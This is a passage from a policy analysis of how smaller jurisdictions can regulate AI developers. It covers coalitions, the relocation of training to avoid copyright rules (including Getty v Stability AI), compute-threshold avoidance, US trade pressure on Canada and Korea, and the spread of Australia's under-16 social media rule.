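The inequality applies to a foreign company that sells directly to the country's residents. Often, though, a local bank or hospital builds its own product on a foreign model. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that small jurisdictions can enforce their rules on such businesses without help from abroad. They expect the businesses that deploy AI to be numerous and mostly modest in size, so a few giants won't dominate the regulator or hire away its staff. Firms that comply have a reason to act against rivals that don't. Deployers also want safer models and shared liability, so they may support rules on developers.

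Hacker and colleagues' argument is weakest for products such as ChatGPT, where the developer is also the deployer. It also depends on markets for AI products staying competitive, which a government can encourage but not guarantee. They accept that local businesses can't fix every risk. For example, a bank can check a chatbot's advice on mortgages, but it can't undo what the model has learned about making weapons. They also think only a few states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can enforce their rules abroad, and that other states need to cooperate if they want to influence developers.

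### When several small markets act together

Suppose ten countries, each with 2% of the invented company's sales, adopt the retraining rule. The company would have left any one of them that adopted it alone, but together they bring in €200 million. It pays for retraining once and loses 2% of its profit in the rest of the world, so its most profitable choice is to stay and change its model for everyone, as it would for a single market of that size. The EU is already such a coalition, since few of its 27 members could get a company to make this change alone.

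The gain depends on the countries requiring the same thing. If the ten countries require ten different tests at €5 million each, the company pays €50 million rather than €5 million. Agreeing on one rule is hard because governments define the models they regulate differently. Of the seventeen jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' sample that define these models, all but the EU and Korea use a written description or the content the models produce. Two countries with different numerical thresholds can compromise on a number, but it is harder to compromise between two written descriptions. Some governments also ban uses outright while others allow them on conditions, so a joint ban written to suit one approach would fit badly into the law of a country that takes the other.

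Countries that stay out of a coalition can also free-ride on it. If ten countries persuade a developer to retrain its model, an eleventh gets the safer model without having risked losing the service. Switzerland may already be benefiting in this way. It has only one instrument in Schwab and colleagues' dataset, which expert reviewers attributed to its reliance on the EU Act's reach beyond the EU's borders.

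Technical standards give small states an easier way to cooperate. Hacker and colleagues point out that international standards bodies usually give each national member one vote, whatever the size of its market. Under the AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards of this kind is presumed to comply. A small country can therefore influence what the EU requires by arguing over a test method, though it needs engineers who can follow the discussion.

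Other joint efforts have not yet set conditions on market access. Finland and Norway lead an initiative, signed by 20 other countries and backed by the EU, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Monitoring could provide the evidence for a common rule, but it does not threaten developers with any loss. Christoph proposes that regulators and safety institutes agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report, while each government still decides what result is good enough. That would lower F for every country that joined without requiring any of them to change its safety standard.

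## Moving model training to escape a rule

A developer that can't make a separate version of its model for one country can still choose where to train its only version. Unlike leaving a market, moving the training costs the developer no sales, as long as the rule covers only training done inside the country. This is the simplest form of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a stricter jurisdiction's rule doesn't apply to it.

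Training is easy to move because it needs a dataset, a cluster of chips and a few people, who can use the cluster over the internet. It produces a file of parameters, which the developer can copy to servers anywhere or publish for download. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, is based on work by researchers in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability AI, a company incorporated in England, gave two of them online access to a cluster supplied by Amazon's cloud business. The model soon had users all over the world. The location of the training decided a large part of the lawsuit that followed.

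### Getty Images v Stability AI

UK copyright applies to copying only when it happens in the UK. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability in London in January 2023 and alleged that 7.3 million of its works had gone into the first version of Stable Diffusion. Getty therefore had to show that at least some of the copying took place in the UK.

Getty inferred that training had taken place in the UK from facts such as Stability's British registration and its UK developers, according to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims*, an account by Bird & Bird, the law firm that defended Stability. This was enough for the claim to survive an attempt to end it early. Seven weeks before the trial, Getty tried to add a 28-page statement on where the development had happened. The judge ruled that it came very late and that allowing all of it would harm Stability's defence. Getty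 dropped the claim after the evidence had closed. The High Court of Justice's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), records that Getty acknowledged there was no evidence of training in the UK.

The court therefore never decided whether unlicensed training infringes UK copyright, and the judge had this stated in a later order, as Mondaq reports. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that AI companies can stay out of reach of UK copyright law by training abroad.

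Getty had another argument that might have closed this route. UK law also forbids importing an "infringing copy", which includes an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article. The judge accepted that a file can be an "article", even though it isn't a physical object. But she dismissed the claim because she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained or stored a copy of the work, and Getty accepted that the model's parameters did not.

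The judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models", according to Tobitt (2025). Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). If Getty wins, a developer that trains a model abroad and offers it for download in Britain will have to show that the training would have been lawful in Britain. A developer that keeps the model on a foreign server and sends British users only the model's answers could still argue that it has imported nothing.

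The High Court's reasoning also depends on what a model contains. A week after the judgment, a Munich court ruled in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this was a form of copying. If a model can contain copies, training it abroad gives less protection, because the copies remain in the model wherever it is used.

### Where training is lawful

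A developer looking for a permissive country has to make sure that the country's law will apply to its training. Japan's 2024 guidance on AI and copyright covers this point. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025), in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025*, explain that for damages the guidance looks to the place where the result of the infringement occurred, and for injunctions to whether someone used the work in Japan. Three facts make it more likely that Japanese law applies:

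- A program collecting training data ran on a server in Japan and copied works in the process.
- Generative AI running on a server in Japan produced output that included existing works.
- An AI service sent such output to users in Japan.

A developer can rent servers in Japan to train its model, and Japan's broad copyright exception will then probably cover the copying. Moving servers doesn't help it avoid rules that depend on where its users are.

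Some people in Japan have seen the exception as a way to attract developers. In *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*, Ueno recalls calling the country a "Paradise for Machine learning" and proposing since 2016 that it make use of the exception. Ueno, who sat on the committee that drafted the guidance, stresses that the exception covers training but doesn't excuse infringing output. Okamoto and Yoshikawa (2024), in *Is Japan still a machine learning paradise?*, doubt that the label still fits. They say the guidance even leaves room for a court to order the destruction of a model that is highly likely to produce infringing works.

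The United States is a more obvious destination, since so many developers already train there, but its law is unsettled. In September 2026 a federal appeals court agreed with a lower court that fair use did not excuse an AI company for training on protected works it had copied, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). The company had built a legal search tool, which the court distinguished from generative AI, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). A chatbot developer can't be sure how American courts would treat it. Losing there could also cost more, because US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work.

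A company may be liable for what its model produces, wherever it trained the model. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court doesn't have to follow this advice, but if it does, a company serving Europeans from a data centre in Texas will have the same reason as one in Paris to stop its model from reproducing news articles.

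### Attaching the duty to sale or use

Legislators can remove much of the advantage of moving training by attaching a duty to the sale or use of a model. The EU's AI Act requires every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including copyright owners' opt-outs. According to Recital 106, in the Act's explanatory preamble, this duty applies wherever the copying for training takes place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's own.

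The Act also reaches foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU, even if the companies never sell the systems there. Without this clause, a European employer could send job applications to a contractor abroad, have the contractor's AI rank them and receive only the ranking. The clause covers AI systems, the products built on models, so it does not by itself regulate the training of a general-purpose model. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU. Some commentators see these provisions as an attempt to stop developers from relocating to escape the Act, but Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian think companies can still find ways around them (*Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025).

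Korea's AI act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. It therefore covers a developer that trains in Oregon and sells in Seoul. Large foreign companies must name a local representative, who deals with the ministry over the company's safety duties.

One objection to the EU's approach is that recitals are not binding on their own. The binding article requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which, like other copyright law, is territorial. A developer that trained in Japan could argue that it did no copying in the EU, so EU copyright law did not apply to its training. The counterargument is that the duty is part of product regulation, and the EU may set conditions on what companies sell there, as it does for imported food. Both readings are plausible, and courts will probably have to choose between them if the Commission penalises a provider for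 ignoring opt-outs during training abroad.

The recital is also open to an objection of principle, because it in effect asks a company training in Japan to respect opt-outs that Japan's legislature chose not to give authors. If many countries did the same, a developer with one worldwide model would have to meet the strictest condition on every point, including conditions set by countries with no connection to the training. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (2025), describe this as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation, and expect it to push governments with similar interests towards forming clubs with common rules.

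Enforcing such a duty is also hard because a regulator can't easily inspect training in another country. Getty spent more than two years in litigation, in a court that could order disclosure, and still had no evidence that any of the training took place in Britain. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, which helps copyright owners see what a company used, but the company writes the summary itself. A small country that attaches a duty to sales also risks losing the product, as it does with any costly rule, because a developer that can no longer escape the duty by moving its training may withdraw from the market.

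### Has any developer moved?

Most of the evidence that copyright law drives training abroad consists of warnings, such as the survey answers in CCIA's British study. Google has complained that UK copyright law "puts a ceiling on the sophistication" of the British AI sector, according to a headline carried by NewsNow's *Copyright Law news*. No major developer is known to have announced moving a training run because of copyright. Stable Diffusion is not an example either, because there is no sign in the judgment that anyone chose its training location to avoid British law.

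Relocation of this kind would be hard to observe. A developer that already trains in the United States can avoid British law by continuing to train there, without closing anything in Britain or announcing a decision. A developer that rents a cluster may only have to choose a different region from the cloud provider's list to train in another country.

Some developers have moved model training abroad to get chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips that American export controls kept out of China. Earlier that year, the Wall Street Journal described Chinese engineers flying to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives and training a model there on rented servers. Developers can therefore move training quickly to escape a rule's effects when enough depends on it. But access to the chips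 they need matters more to most developers than avoiding a risk of copyright claims.

An invented example shows how copyright compares with the cost of computing. Suppose a training run uses 70,000 chips for 90 days, at a rent of $2.00 per chip per hour in one country and $2.20 in another. The run costs about $302 million in the cheaper country and $30 million more in the other. If the cheaper country required a licence at $1 a picture, the developer would stay if it had to license only the 7.3 million Getty works, but would leave if it had to license all 5 billion images in LAION's collection. Licence fees would cancel out the saving on computing at about 30 million pictures, less than 1% of that collection. Copyright can therefore matter more than the cost of power and chips in choosing where to train, even if a developer has to pay for only a small share of the works it copies. A developer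 that expects claims from just a few large owners has much less reason to move. Staff add little to the cost of moving, since researchers can work on a foreign cluster from home.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, provide the best evidence that data laws affect where computing takes place. They counted new data centres in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet, to grade the full text of each country's law on sending personal data abroad, from 0, no restriction, to 6, where a regulator must approve every transfer. A human reviewer agreed with the model on all 20 laws in a random check. By 2024, 71 countries had a law at least as strict as the GDPR, which is grade 4. Kässi and Lehdonvirta compared the number of new data centres in each country before and after it passed its law with the number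 in countries that had not yet passed one or never did.

| Countries | New data centres a year before the law | Extra per year after it | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 0.7 | −1.2 to 2.6 |
| Industries closer to consumers | 4.0 | 1.3 | 0.02 to 2.6 |
| Industries further from consumers | 2.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 to 0.6 |
| Larger economies | 4.8 | 1.0 | −0.1 to 2.2 |
| Smaller economies | 0.04 | 0.005 | −0.08 to 0.09 |

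The only clear increase in data centres, of about a third, was in countries whose industries are close to consumers and so presumably handle more personal data. Even there, the margin of error almost includes zero. Cryptocurrency mining centres, which a data protection law doesn't affect, did not increase, so a general drive to attract data centres is an unlikely explanation. The effect was larger where electricity was cheap. Neighbouring countries didn't lose data centres, but the test covered only countries in the same region, so it could not detect a shift from Europe to America.

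These laws pull computing into a country by restricting data from leaving it, whereas a copyright rule that covers only copying inside the country would push computing out. The study supports the idea that companies place computing partly according to law, but it doesn't measure how strongly copyright law affects that choice. It covers the processing of personal data, and it counts sites, so a large training cluster counts the same as a small server hall. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also argue that users' need for quick responses usually keeps computing work on the same continent, but that limit doesn't apply to training, when no user is waiting for an answer.

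### Avoiding a rule without moving

A company can also escape a rule by changing what it calls its product or how it builds it. Yew and colleagues describe ways to do this under the AI Act and call it "avoision", which means obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They cite estimates that making a system comply can cost up to €400,000, or add as much as 17% to development costs. Companies also face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, so they have good reason to look for a lawful way around the rules.

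A company might argue that the Act doesn't cover its product. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so a firm could have an employee make the final decision and say that the software only gives advice. Yew and colleagues think it is unclear whether the Act would then apply. The argument looks weak, because software that works out a recommendation by itself already has some autonomy before the employee reads it. Seed companies had more success with a similar move. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, they used radiation and chemicals to produce seeds that had similar qualities but weren't covered by the rules.

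Companies can also try to avoid the Act's requirements by using its exemptions for open-source models and scientific research, or by fitting a product into a less regulated category. Chrysler designed a 2001 model so that American environmental rules classed it as a light truck, which faced easier requirements than a passenger car. An AI company could likewise describe a hiring tool as something other than a high-risk system. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such avoidance under the Act, which was still new, and based their predictions largely on older cases such as Chrysler's.

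Developers can avoid a compute threshold by staying just below it. Under the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, a developer could stop training at 9 × 10^24 and make up the difference with better data, or by having the finished model do more computation for each answer. It could also train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, though the Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computation used to generate that output. The guidelines also treat a business that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original's training computation. A business could therefore use up to 10^25 operations, as much as the systemic-risk threshold itself, to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25. Korea's rule is easier to stay under, because its safety duties apply only to models that pass a higher compute threshold and meet two other conditions.

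If a developer avoids extra duties by training a weaker model below the threshold, the public faces less of the risk the rule was meant to control. But the rule fails if the smaller training run produces an equally capable model. In both cases the developer is still within the government's reach, so officials can lower the threshold or add a capability test. If training has moved abroad, changing the threshold achieves nothing unless the duty also applies to models offered in the jurisdiction. Researchers could look for avoidance by checking whether models cluster just below 10^25 operations, but they would need reliable figures for training computation, which developers seldom publish.

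## Trade pressure from larger states

A rule on AI sales applies to developers wherever they train their models, but developers can ask their own governments to object. For most frontier developers, that is the US government, which can respond to a software rule by threatening the regulating country's car exports. Trade threats, the most direct form of coercion, can stop a weaker state's rule from taking hold. Coercion can also spread the stronger state's own rules, as when the EU rewards privacy laws with access to European data.

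### Copyright terms in American trade agreements

The United States has spread its copyright rules by trading access to its market for changes in its partners' laws. In a 2003 trade agreement with the United States, Singapore promised to protect works for 70 years after the author's death instead of 50, and to act against tools that break digital locks. Australia accepted similar terms in 2004 and South Korea in 2007.

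The trade agreements did not require any partner to adopt fair use, the American rule that lets a court excuse unlicensed copying after weighing such things as its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. Korea's agreement only confirmed that each side may have fair use exceptions. Singapore and Korea added the rule themselves while rewriting their copyright laws to comply with the agreements, partly to balance the stronger protection they had promised. Australia lengthened its copyright term but never adopted fair use, although its law reform commission recommended it in 2014. Coercion therefore explains the longer copyright terms well but explains fair use only indirectly, since the agreements prompted a decision that each government made for itself.

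The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in 2016, is a better test of coercion. It included the 70-year copyright term that American negotiators wanted. President Trump withdrew the United States in January 2017, and the other eleven countries then suspended 22 provisions, including the 70-year term. Canada kept its 50-year term until a later agreement with the United States and Mexico required 70 years, and it changed its law at the end of 2022. If Canada's government had been persuaded of the merits of longer copyright, it would have had no reason to wait. Japan did move to 70 years in 2018, but by then it had promised the EU the same.

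American companies now want their government to press for looser copyright rules on AI training. In comments to the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade policy, the technology trade body CCIA (2026) objected to laws that restrict AI training, including India's proposed fee for training on copyrighted works.

### Canada's digital services tax

Canada's digital services tax took effect in June 2024. It charged large technology companies 3% of their revenue from Canadian users, retroactive to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. Three days before the payments were due, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later Canada announced that it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

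Canada's Parliament approved the repeal of its digital services tax on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). Under the Government of Canada's *Budget 2025 Implementation Act, No. 1* (2026), the repeal is treated as having taken effect on 20 June 2024, so in law the tax never applied. The revenue agency had already collected about C$647 million and expected to finish refunding it on 30 April, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Set to Complete Refunds of Defunct Digital Services Tax* (2026). The case meets all of Simmons and colleagues' requirements for coercion.

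Other countries kept similar taxes. *CCIA Releases Report on Cost, Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (Wham, 2026) puts 2025 receipts from digital services taxes in Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria at about $3.6 billion, 20% more than in 2024. Britain kept its 2% tax, the largest of the five by revenue, when it made a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. Italy extended its tax to companies with little revenue in Italy.

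Dependence on the American market explains much of the difference, since Canada sends about three quarters of its goods exports there, a far larger share than any of the five European countries. Canada also gave up less, because it did not yet rely on the revenue. But dependence isn't the whole explanation, since India sends only about a fifth of its goods exports to the United States and still abolished its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025 while negotiating with Washington.

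In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, regardless of any existing trade deal, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). He had fewer legal means to impose such a tariff than a year earlier. In February the Supreme Court had struck down his "reciprocal" tariffs on nearly every country, and the 10% global tariff he announced to replace them could last only 150 days.

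The main remaining option was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs after the Trade Representative has investigated a foreign practice and found it, for example, discriminatory and harmful to American commerce. The investigation makes a threat slower to carry out, and the discrimination test gives companies a legal reason to describe foreign rules as discriminatory. The June threat did not end the debate in Europe. Five months later, EU leaders were due to discuss a 3% digital tax to help fund the EU's budget, according to *Digital Services Tax* (Peters, 2026).

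### Korea's platform and AI rules

Korea has faced more varied complaints than Canada, and for longer. In August 2025 six industry groups wrote to the US commerce secretary about Korea's plans to regulate online platforms and about AI legislation resembling the EU's. Asia Business Daily's *Six Organizations Including CCIA Send Letter to US Secretary of Commerce* reports that the groups wanted a commitment from Korea at the two presidents' upcoming summit.

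In November, Korea and the United States published the terms of a trade and investment deal. Both governments committed to ensuring that American companies would not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers in digital rules, including those on platforms and network usage fees. The Consumer Choice Center (2026), a free-market advocacy group, cites the deal alongside Korea's fines on Qualcomm and Google. The commitment does not name any AI rule, but it covers digital services in general, so American officials could try to apply it to one.

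Other agreements since 2025 contain narrower promises. Malaysia agreed in October 2025 not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies, and to consult the United States before making certain digital trade agreements with other countries. The EU confirmed in August 2025 that it would not adopt network fees, but refused to include its platform laws in the deal. These clauses concern money and market access rather than the testing of AI models.

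The complaints continued after Korea's promise. The Trade Representative's annual report on trade barriers, published in March 2026, gave Korea ten pages, three more than the year before. Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers* reports that a new section covered AI equipment purchases, including one of advanced chips for which the science ministry had restricted bids.

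In July a committee of the US House of Representatives accused Korea of "discriminatory attacks" on the online retailer Coupang and other American companies (The Korea Times, *House committee issues report accusing Korea of 'discriminatory attacks' on Coupang*, 2026). Coupang, which has an American parent company but does nearly all its business in Korea, had leaked the data of about 33 million users. Korea's trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, spent four days in Washington that month and told ten members of Congress, as well as Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business and Qualcomm, that Korean digital law does not discriminate, according to the Korean news site inews24.

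In late November the Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods, citing excess manufacturing capacity. The proposal stays within the ceiling the two countries had agreed (The Korea Times, *US proposes excess capacity tariffs on Korean goods within agreed 15% ceiling*, 2026). Lee (2026) adds in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led overcapacity* that the rate could rise to 25% if consultations fail or Korea does not meet its commitments, which include a pledge to invest $350 billion and the promise on digital rules. Korean officials drafting digital rules therefore have to consider the tariff threat, even though its stated ground is manufacturing capacity.

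### Counting the complaints

The best-known count covers 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups sent to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, reports this count but credits it only to "a recent mapping of industry submissions". Public Citizen, an American consumer group, has mapped similar submissions, and the two are sometimes easy to confuse. Its 2025 *Map* covered over a hundred policies, but it counted policies rather than complaints, and several groups can complain about one policy.

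| Who counted | What they counted | Total | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed, reported by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives | Complaints by ten lobby groups | 260 | More than 40 countries |
| Public Citizen, 2025 | Policies that industry complained about | More than 100 | More than 45 jurisdictions |
| CCIA, October 2025 | Barriers to digital trade | 516 | 61 countries |
| CCIA, October 2026 | Barriers to digital trade | 778 | 76 countries |

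CCIA's count of digital trade barriers rose by half in a year, from 516 (CCIA, 2025). Some of that growth comes from a wider definition, with three new categories covering satellites and undersea cables, imports of equipment, and funding duties for film and television (Jones, 2026). As a lobby group, CCIA also gains from a long list, so its count is a better measure of its demands than of foreign regulation.

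The government has taken up many of these demands. Public Citizen later found that the Trade Representative's 2026 report targeted digital policies in 76 countries, up from 65 the year before. Public Citizen campaigns against this trade policy, but anyone can check its comparison using the published report and the companies' comments. The match between the two doesn't prove that lobbying changed officials' minds, because they may already have disliked these rules and welcomed the list.

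### What counts as discrimination

In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum against what its title called "overseas extortion" of American companies. The companies mainly argue that governments set thresholds that look neutral but that few other companies meet. Wham says digital services taxes apply only above revenue levels, and only to kinds of business, that are typical of large American exporters, so those exporters bear almost all of the burden. Americans for Tax Reform (2025), an anti-tax group, objects that fines based on worldwide revenue make American companies fund foreign treasuries.

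The most detailed figures concern Korea's competition authority. *South Korea's Antitrust Regime Burdens American Innovators* (Nicastro, Balbontin and Kim, 2026) found that the authority's average penalty on an American company between 2016 and 2025 was 21 times its average penalty on a Korean one. Without cases of abuse of a dominant position, which make up 87% of the American penalties, the ratio falls to three, which suggests that a few very large cases produce most of the gap. Korea also bases these penalties on the sales involved, so a bigger company pays more for the same offence. A fair test would compare American and Korean companies with similar sales and similar conduct.

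Yeo and Public Citizen reply that the rules serve ordinary public purposes and apply to everyone who meets the criteria. Public Citizen adds that American legislators have proposed or passed many similar laws. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, reports that Korean companies complain that their country's AI act places a heavier burden on them than on foreign firms. Mok also cites a survey of 101 local AI start-ups, which found that 98% had no system for complying. Small firms may lack such systems under any new law, so the survey is weak evidence of who bears the heavier burden, but the result would be surprising if the law had been designed to protect local firms.

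Korea's government and CCIA mean different things by discrimination. The government considers a law non-discriminatory if it applies the same criteria to companies of every nationality, whereas CCIA considers it discriminatory if the companies that meet those criteria are mostly American. The difference matters for AI safety because a middle power has by definition no frontier developer, so any duty it limits to frontier models falls entirely on foreign companies, most of them American. By CCIA's definition, such a rule is discriminatory however it is written. CCIA has already called Korea's computation thresholds discriminatory, although no model met the standard when the science ministry drafted it.

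### Whether pressure has ended an AI safety rule

No government is known to have repealed an AI safety rule to settle a trade dispute, but American companies have asked the US government for help against such rules. In March 2025, CCIA, the US Chamber of Commerce and other groups urged the administration to "deter adoption of detrimental AI policies" abroad, according to Agence Europe's *Digital and tech industry urges Donald Trump to oppose European AI regulations*. CCIA also asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium on its AI law, warning that CCIA members and others might otherwise stay out of the market. The law has been in force since March 2026.

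Korea is the closest case. Its AI act includes safety duties for developers above the threshold, and the government kept them through the tariff talks of 2025 and the complaints of 2026. The government softened the act by delaying fines for at least a year, but Korean start-ups also wanted more time. President Lee Jae-myung urged lawmakers to listen to industry's concerns, which Mok describes as those of Korean companies.

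Some campaigners think the EU has already yielded to American pressure. EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation writing with other civil society groups, argued in April that tariff threats and entry bans on people who work on technology regulation had hindered European enforcement. The most obvious possible example of yielding is the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, had publicly asked for a pause in July 2025. The duties on general-purpose models, which affect American developers more, stayed in force, and the Commission used its powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026. If American pressure had decided the matter, one would expect the EU to have postponed the general-purpose duties instead.

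Canada's AI bill is an even weaker example of trade pressure. It lapsed in January 2025, before Trump returned to office and began using tariffs in this way. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives presents the bill's failure as an example of industry influence, and industry did dominate the consultations.

These cases can't show how many rules trade pressure has prevented. When a ministry leaves a duty out of its first draft, there is no repeal or announcement to find. Internal drafts and notes from trade talks might reveal such decisions, but governments rarely publish either. There have also been few binding AI safety rules outside the EU that could be repealed.

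### Which rules draw pressure

Restrictions on sending data abroad account for the largest share of the 260 complaints, followed by digital services taxes and rules on cloud services. All three now cost large American companies money through taxes, duplicate data centres or lost contracts. AI safety rules mostly don't, and Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000 would be negligible for a large developer.

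Fear of a precedent can explain the complaint about Korea's thresholds, but cost can't. The companies believe that rules spread. In July 2025 the NFTC, an American trade association, joined others in praising Trump for getting Canada to rescind its tax (NFTC 2025). They also wanted commitments that the EU would not write similar thresholds into future laws, and objected to the EU promoting such laws in third countries. Americans for Tax Reform warned of European-style rules in Korea and Japan. Lobbyists have an interest in presenting each law as the first of many, so these statements are evidence of what they fear rather than evidence that rules actually spread.

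Rules that are voluntary, or that mostly bind organisations other than large American developers, seem to avoid trade disputes. Australia's action against nudify services fell on small companies, and the United States passed its own law against fake nude images in 2025. Brazil's duty to report AI incidents binds Brazilian courts. Singapore's testing toolkit is voluntary, and American officials helped match it to their own framework. Each of these still governs how people use AI, but none imposes a charge or a new legal duty on large American developers. Governments worried about the most capable models face a harder problem, because a duty on the developers of those models would almost by design fall on large American companies.

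### The threat to tax data centres abroad

Trump extended the pressure to American companies on 20 November 2026, when he threatened "a tremendous tax" on those that build data centres in other countries. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he singled out a proposed centre in Finland and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials. He gave no rate or starting date. He justified the threat by saying that China would otherwise take all the data centres, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). He also wanted the centres built in the United States, where many communities have turned against them.

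Under such a tax, a middle power that loosened its copyright law to attract American data centres would gain less from doing so. One with strict rules would have less investment to lose, but also fewer servers on its own soil to inspect. The effects would depend heavily on whether the tax covered companies that rent computing from a foreign owner, as Chinese developers already do in South-East Asia, or only those that build data centres.

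## When a middle power's safety rule is copied and when it is evaded

A middle power's rule can fail because companies leave the market, train their models elsewhere or ask their own government to threaten tariffs. It can also fail because no other government adopts it. The table lists nine conditions that seemed to help rules spread in the earlier cases, each with a case that supports it and a case that fits it badly.

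| Condition | Supporting case | Case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| *The rule* | | |
| Companies lose little by it | Safety institutes, which bind no company, spread to ten governments in under three years | Data protection laws are costly, and most countries have one |
| A small government can draft it | ASEAN's guide follows Singapore's framework topic by topic | Kenya has drafted a long AI bill with few officials to enforce it |
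| It governs deployment | Governments copied the EU's list of high-risk uses, but not its category of general-purpose models | South Korea put duties on developers |
| *The setting* | | |
| The public is worried | Bans on nudify services | Japan and Singapore passed copyright exceptions when few people had heard of text and data mining |
| Results are visible | Ticino banned smoking in bars after Italy did | Governments copied the EU's AI Act before it had results |
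| The countries share a legal tradition | Israel's opinion on AI training relied on American-style fair use | Britain's copyright reformers looked to Japan and the EU |
| *The carrier* | | |
| A treaty or international text | Convention 108 and the OECD guidelines on privacy | No country had ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty by March 2026 |
| A large market | Japan and New Zealand changed their privacy rules to gain access to European data | Copyright exceptions spread without one |
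| A network of officials | All nine middle powers in Schwab and colleagues' sample that signed the Seoul statement have an evaluation body | Vietnam belongs to ASEAN but passed a binding AI law |

Of these conditions, visible results seem to matter least, because governments copied safety institutes, copyright exceptions and parts of the AI Act before they could know how well any of them worked. A carrier seems to matter most, since the parts of Sweden's Data Act that had one spread far more widely than its licence, which had none. Cost to companies affects both how they respond to a rule and how hard they lobby against it.

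A list drawn from these cases will naturally fit them. A fairer test is a rule that played no part in writing it.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

In late 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law that requires social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. It took effect on 10 December 2025 and covers ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Reddit and X.

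The listed factors give a mixed forecast for this rule. It is easy to draft because its core is a single number, it governs deployment, and parents in many countries were already worried. But platforms lose users and have to check ages, and the rule's results were not yet known when other governments were considering it. No treaty or large market helped it spread either. If that kind of support matters most, only a few countries should have copied the law over several years.

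National age restrictions on social media have spread much faster than data protection laws did in the 1970s, when about one country a year passed its first such law. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) lists eleven countries that had passed or implemented age restrictions by mid-October 2026: Australia, Brazil, China, Egypt, Gabon, Indonesia, Malaysia, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Seven countries had restrictions in force, and more than 60 were formally exploring them. Britain announced its ban in June 2026 (Husain, *The UK has just banned social media for under-16s*), six months after Australia's took effect.

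Not all of the eleven copied Australia. China limited children's time online years earlier, and Vietnam issued a decree on under-16s' accounts a few weeks before Australia's parliament voted. Australia and some of the others may have taken the idea from *The Anxious Generation*, a best-selling 2024 book in which Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University, proposed an under-16 limit. The evidence of Australian influence is strongest for Britain, whose government said in January 2026 that ministers would visit Australia to learn about its approach.

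Governments mostly adopted the principle but changed the details. The minimum age, the services covered and the method of checking age differ between the countries that have acted. The European Commission has proposed a ban for under-13s with restrictions up to 15, which would override national plans in all 27 member states. Canada's bill focuses on safer design, and Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or opposed a full ban. Perrino concludes that governments generally prefer design requirements to bans.

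### What other governments could have learned from it

eSafety, the Australian regulator, is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. Its first results come from March 2026, three months after the law took effect.

| Under-16s who | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had a social media account | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
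| Felt they were missing out by not having social media | 43.3% | 36.3% |

The share of children with an account fell by about a fifth, but the share using social media fell by only about a twentieth. Most children who had accounts before the law kept them or opened new ones, and the main reason they gave was weak age checks.

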